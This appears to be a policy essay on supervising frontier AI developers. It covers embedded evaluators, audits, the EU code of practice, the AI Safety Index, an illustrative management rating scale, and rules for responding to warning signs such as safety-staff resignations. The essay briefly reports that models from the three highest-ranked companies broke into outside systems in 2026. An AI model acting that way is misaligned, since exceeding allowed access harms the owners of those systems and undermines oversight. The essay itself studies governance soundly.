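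Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to see things as its managers do, or hope to work there. A LessWrong essay, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, treats this capture as the main problem with permanent supervision. Mowshowitz thinks the work of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. American law bars a senior bank examiner from taking a job at the examined bank for a year after leaving the agency. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotating evaluators would help too. A new team of examiners soon found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, which the previous team had rated satisfactory.

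### Audits and governance duties

Charnock and colleagues quote two provisions of SB 315, an Illinois law on frontier AI. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with that section of the law. SB 53 doesn't require an annual audit, but no completed audit under SB 315 is publicly known. The audit would also mainly check compliance, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework might pass.

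The EU's code covers management more directly. Its safety chapter commits signatories to making their board or a board committee responsible for overseeing serious risks, assigning the management of those risks to particular people, and giving those people enough money, staff and computing power. It also lists evidence of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff use. This is probably the closest existing text to a definition of a management rating, but nobody converts the evidence into a grade.

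OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply either way, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code also requires independent outside evaluation of models, with some exceptions. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations, which suggests that the office has not yet settled what it will expect of such evaluations.

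The heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that the accord, which has no legal force, also calls for a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented its four assessors as part of keeping its promise to use outside evaluators. The auditors' funding, access and reporting lines were still unsettled when CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) examined the plans in October.

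| Measure | State in late 2026 | What it could show about management |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when a senior safety officer leaves | Proposal | That an important post is empty |
| Confidential exit interviews by an overseer | Proposal | Which records to request |
| Regular government interviews with staff | Proposal | Whether concerns are spreading or recurring |
| Embedded evaluators | Pilots, on terms agreed with the companies | How quickly executives fix known weaknesses |
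| SB 315 audit | Legal duty | Whether the company complies with the law |
| Governance duties in the EU code | In use by signatories | Who is responsible for risk, and with what resources |
| White House accord's auditor and board committee | Voluntary promise | Depends on terms not yet settled |

### The AI Safety Index as an outside grade

The best-known grade for AI developers is the AI Safety Index, first published in 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. The panel relies on evidence that the institute gathers from public sources and a voluntary survey of the companies.

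The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-. The governance section is the most relevant to management because it examines company structure and whistleblowing policies.

The index has a published method, covers every company at the same time, and comes out often enough to show changes. But its experts can't demand minutes or question staff, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more. The overall grade also combines management with subjects such as how well a model resists misuse, just as a bank's composite rating combines management with loans. A company that gets a D faces no consequences. The three highest-ranked companies all had models break into outside systems in 2026, but a shared contractor's error makes this a poor test of the grades.

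An overseer could use the governance part of the index to decide which company to visit first. It would be a poor basis for restricting a company, because one that doesn't publish its controls can score the same as one with bad controls.

### An illustrative management scale

The following scale is an illustration, and no authority uses it. It adapts the five grades of the bank management rating and relies on what an overseer with access to records could observe. The time limits are guesses.

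| Grade | Observable evidence |
|---|---|
| 1, strong | A named safety officer can delay a release. Every written safety objection receives a written answer before release. The board's minutes show directors questioning the evidence. No correction is overdue. |
| 2, satisfactory | The same powers exist. A few answers or corrections are late, but each has an owner and a date. If the safety officer leaves, someone with equal authority takes over within 30 days. |
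| 3, needs improvement | The post with power to delay a release is empty for more than 30 days, or a correction misses its deadline without good reason, or the company skips a promised test without recording why, or directors receive a serious warning and make no decision. |
| 4, deficient | The same weakness survives a second deadline, or executives punish someone for an honest report, or they mislead the board or the overseer about a safety check. |
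| 5, critically deficient | Nobody in the company can stop a dangerous release or training run, or the company withholds or falsifies essential records, and the board can't or won't correct it. |

The table doesn't list resignations themselves, only what follows them, such as an empty post or an unanswered objection. It also leaves out the number of employee complaints, because penalising a company for complaints would encourage it to silence its staff.

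The scale still leaves room for judgment. Two graders could disagree about whether a reason for missing a deadline was good, or whether a dismissal was punishment. An overseer could have two teams grade the company separately, then publish how often they disagreed. It could also let graders depart from the table by one grade, with written reasons, to handle cases the table's drafters did not foresee.

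### Who would have the power to act

The most developed argument for giving a public body this role is Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. They might begin by spreading good practice between companies, then delay releases, require changes or revoke a licence if they found serious risks.

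Wills argues that this suits AI because its worst risks are still speculative, so a government could learn first and hold back rigid rules until it needed them. He accepts that supervisors could act arbitrarily, defer to companies that pay far better salaries, expand their remit, or become a target for hackers, but he thinks careful design can contain these problems. In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he acknowledges that supervisors sometimes wield real power with little accountability, though often effectively. The history of Silicon Valley Bank suggests another danger, that supervisors with plenty of discretion may use it to delay action.

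Other proposals would change who supervises AI developers or what the supervisor examines. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers as organisations, instead of particular models or uses. A management grade would suit that approach. Thomas (2026) proposed an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have since backed similar plans. Such a body could pay for expertise more easily than a government agency, but the companies it graded would fund it.

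Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws on the post-2008 banking reforms to propose an early warning and response system for models that developers use internally. He stresses that discovering a risk is different from acting on it, and that reviewing models one at a time can miss risks building up across the industry. For example, such reviews could miss a risk like the contractor whose test machines exposed four developers.

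None of these proposals is law. NPR describes the White House accord as a signal that the government would not regulate for now, and the conditions that two state attorneys general placed on OpenAI give their states some influence over that one company. The rules below would therefore require powers that no American overseer yet has.

### Three rules for responding

Under an inquiry rule, a signal only allows the overseer to ask questions and demand records. Under an explain-or-wait rule, a signal triggers a temporary restriction on the company, which ends when the company gives a satisfactory explanation. Under a ladder rule, a signal allows the same inquiry as the first rule, but if the overseer verifies a weakness and the company doesn't correct it, the company moves one step up a fixed series of restrictions.

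Bank supervisors have used versions of the last approach, from reclassifying a poorly rated bank to capping Wells Fargo's growth. An overseer of AI developers could use the following escalating steps.

| Step | Restriction until the company corrects the weakness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly progress reports to the overseer, and 30 days' notice of any major release |
| 2 | An independent review before each major release |
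| 3 | No release of a more capable model, and a limit on the use of internal AI agents |
| 4 | Suspension of permission to train the largest models, or replacement of the responsible executives |

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on 31 March, and on 1 March its head of safety and both deputies resign. In an innocent version, the three are founding a company together, they finished the safety tests in February, and an experienced colleague takes over with the same powers. In a serious version, executives cut the tests from six weeks to two, the three objected in writing, and nobody now has the authority to delay the release.

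| Rule | Innocent version | Serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The company answers questions for a few days and releases on time | The overseer finds the objections by about 20 March and tells the board, which may ignore them |
| Explain or wait | The release is on hold from 1 March until the overseer accepts the explanation, perhaps two weeks later | The release stays on hold until the full tests are done |
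| Ladder | The same as under the inquiry rule | The overseer orders the full tests on 20 March, and the company moves to step 1 if it has not completed them by the deadline |

The inquiry rule does the least damage when a signal is a false alarm, and officials would find it harder to abuse. An official who disliked a company's politics could still burden it with inquiries, so the law should define which events open one and apply the same list to every developer. The rule's weakness is that when the danger is serious, an overseer who knows about it can only send inquiries. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions".

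The explain-or-wait rule puts the burden on the party with the information, and it is the only one of the three that takes effect before the overseer has verified anything. But it makes a resignation far too powerful. Three employees could stop a release by leaving together, whether or not their objection was sound. Others might be afraid to leave because delaying the product could hurt the value of their colleagues' shares. Executives would have a reason to offer safety leaders large bonuses for staying until the release, or to appoint people who would never object. A hostile official could also delay a release by repeatedly rejecting explanations.

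A hold also needs a time limit. An open-ended hold would penalize the company for the overseer's slowness, but an understaffed overseer couldn't enforce one that ended automatically. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposed framework for testing models before release. The government evaluator can't block a release, and the developer may proceed if the evaluator misses a deadline, so the requirement's strength depends on the agency's capacity. A compromise would end the hold after ten working days unless the overseer named a specific missing test or record, which would extend it once by another ten working days.

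The ladder rule is fairer because the company faces consequences only for a problem that the overseer has verified and the company has had a chance to correct. It also gives executives little reason to hide a resignation, since the consequences depend on how they respond. But verification and a deadline take time. If the overseer gives the company 30 days from 20 March, the model will be public before the deadline arrives. If the company publishes the model's weights, a later order can't undo the release. The ladder must therefore require the company to complete, before a planned release, any correction that bears directly on it.

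To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose four of 20 cases like this one are serious. The explain-or-wait rule would put 16 careful companies on hold to catch the four. The ladder with the pre-release provision would hold none of the 16, but two dangerous releases would go ahead if the overseer could verify the weakness before release in only half of the serious cases. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm a bad release could do, and nobody can estimate that well.

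An overseer could combine the strengths of these rules. Any listed signal could open an inquiry, and the ladder could govern verified weaknesses. The overseer could reserve an immediate hold for when a major release is at most 30 days away and nobody at the company has the authority to delay it. An overseer can check that in a day without guessing at anyone's motives. The company could end the hold by giving a qualified person that authority, so resignations would not stop the release for long. The hold would apply only in the serious version of the case, where it would begin at once and the new safety officer would then have to answer the written objections. If the company appointed someone compliant who left the objections unanswered, the overseer could see that and use the ladder.

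### Protecting staff who talk

All three rules fail if employees won't speak. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the three told OpenAI's board their dismissal frightened the remaining staff. OpenAI denies dismissing people for raising concerns, but even if that is true, employees who believe otherwise will say less.

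Whistleblower laws help employees after retaliation. An overseer could reduce the risk of retaliation beforehand by making conversations with employees routine, letting any employee contact the overseer's staff without telling the company, and defining in writing which technical secrets are off limits. It should also base findings on documents wherever it can. An anonymous quotation may still identify the speaker in a safety team of eight people, so the overseer could include in its findings only opinions that several people held or a record supported.

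If anonymous surveys show that staff have serious concerns but nobody raises any in interviews, the overseer should suspect that staff are afraid to speak, and either return with different interviewers or talk to people who left a year ago. The overseer should not lower the grade just because interviewees raise no concerns, since a well-run company may have little to report.

### Reasons, appeals and publication

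Requiring written reasons is the easiest way to guard against arbitrary power. An overseer that restricts a company should have to state the weakness, the evidence, the correction that would end the restriction, and the date of its next review. A court or legislature can then spot misuse more easily by comparing how the overseer treated two companies with the same fault. If restrictions expired unless the overseer renewed them with fresh reasons, a company also would not stay restricted just because the overseer had forgotten about it.

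Under 12 U.S.C. 4806, each supervisor must let banks appeal important decisions, including ratings, to an official within the agency who doesn't report to the person who made the decision. Yet Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks rarely appealed and seldom won. They may accept most decisions as correct, or they may fear annoying an examiner who will be back next year. An AI developer would also have to keep working with a resident evaluator after an appeal, which is a reason to send its appeals to a separate panel.

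The more severe the restriction, the faster the appeal should be. A company that objects to monthly reports can wait two months for a ruling, but a company whose release is on hold needs one sooner. A panel might have to rule on a hold within five working days, with the hold staying in force until then. A limit on training could cost the company far more, so a court should probably be able to suspend it unless the overseer shows an immediate danger.

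The case for keeping management grades secret is weaker for AI developers than for banks. AI developers have no depositors who might start a run, so a poor grade could hurt a company's reputation or share price without causing a sudden collapse. Publishing grades would let outsiders check whether the overseer was lenient with a favoured company. But immediate publication might reveal an unrepaired security flaw or identify an employee, and companies would fight harder over every grade. The overseer could reasonably tell the board at once and publish the grade and reasons after 90 days, leaving out details that could help an attacker.

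Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar balance for embedded evaluators. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were only embarrassing. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government agency if they remained unresolved. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. These reports would let outsiders see whether the developer had corrected a weakness, which they can rarely do now.

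The overseer should also record every signal that opened an inquiry and what the inquiry found, even if it found nothing. With perhaps ten developers, it would take far too long to learn whether resignations predict disasters. But 50 inquiries over a few years could give a rough idea of how often an inquiry into a resignation finds a verified weakness. If inquiries into resignations found a weakness in 40 per cent of cases and inquiries into missed deadlines did so in 10 per cent, the overseer would know to spend more time on resignations, and could drop triggers that almost never led to a finding.
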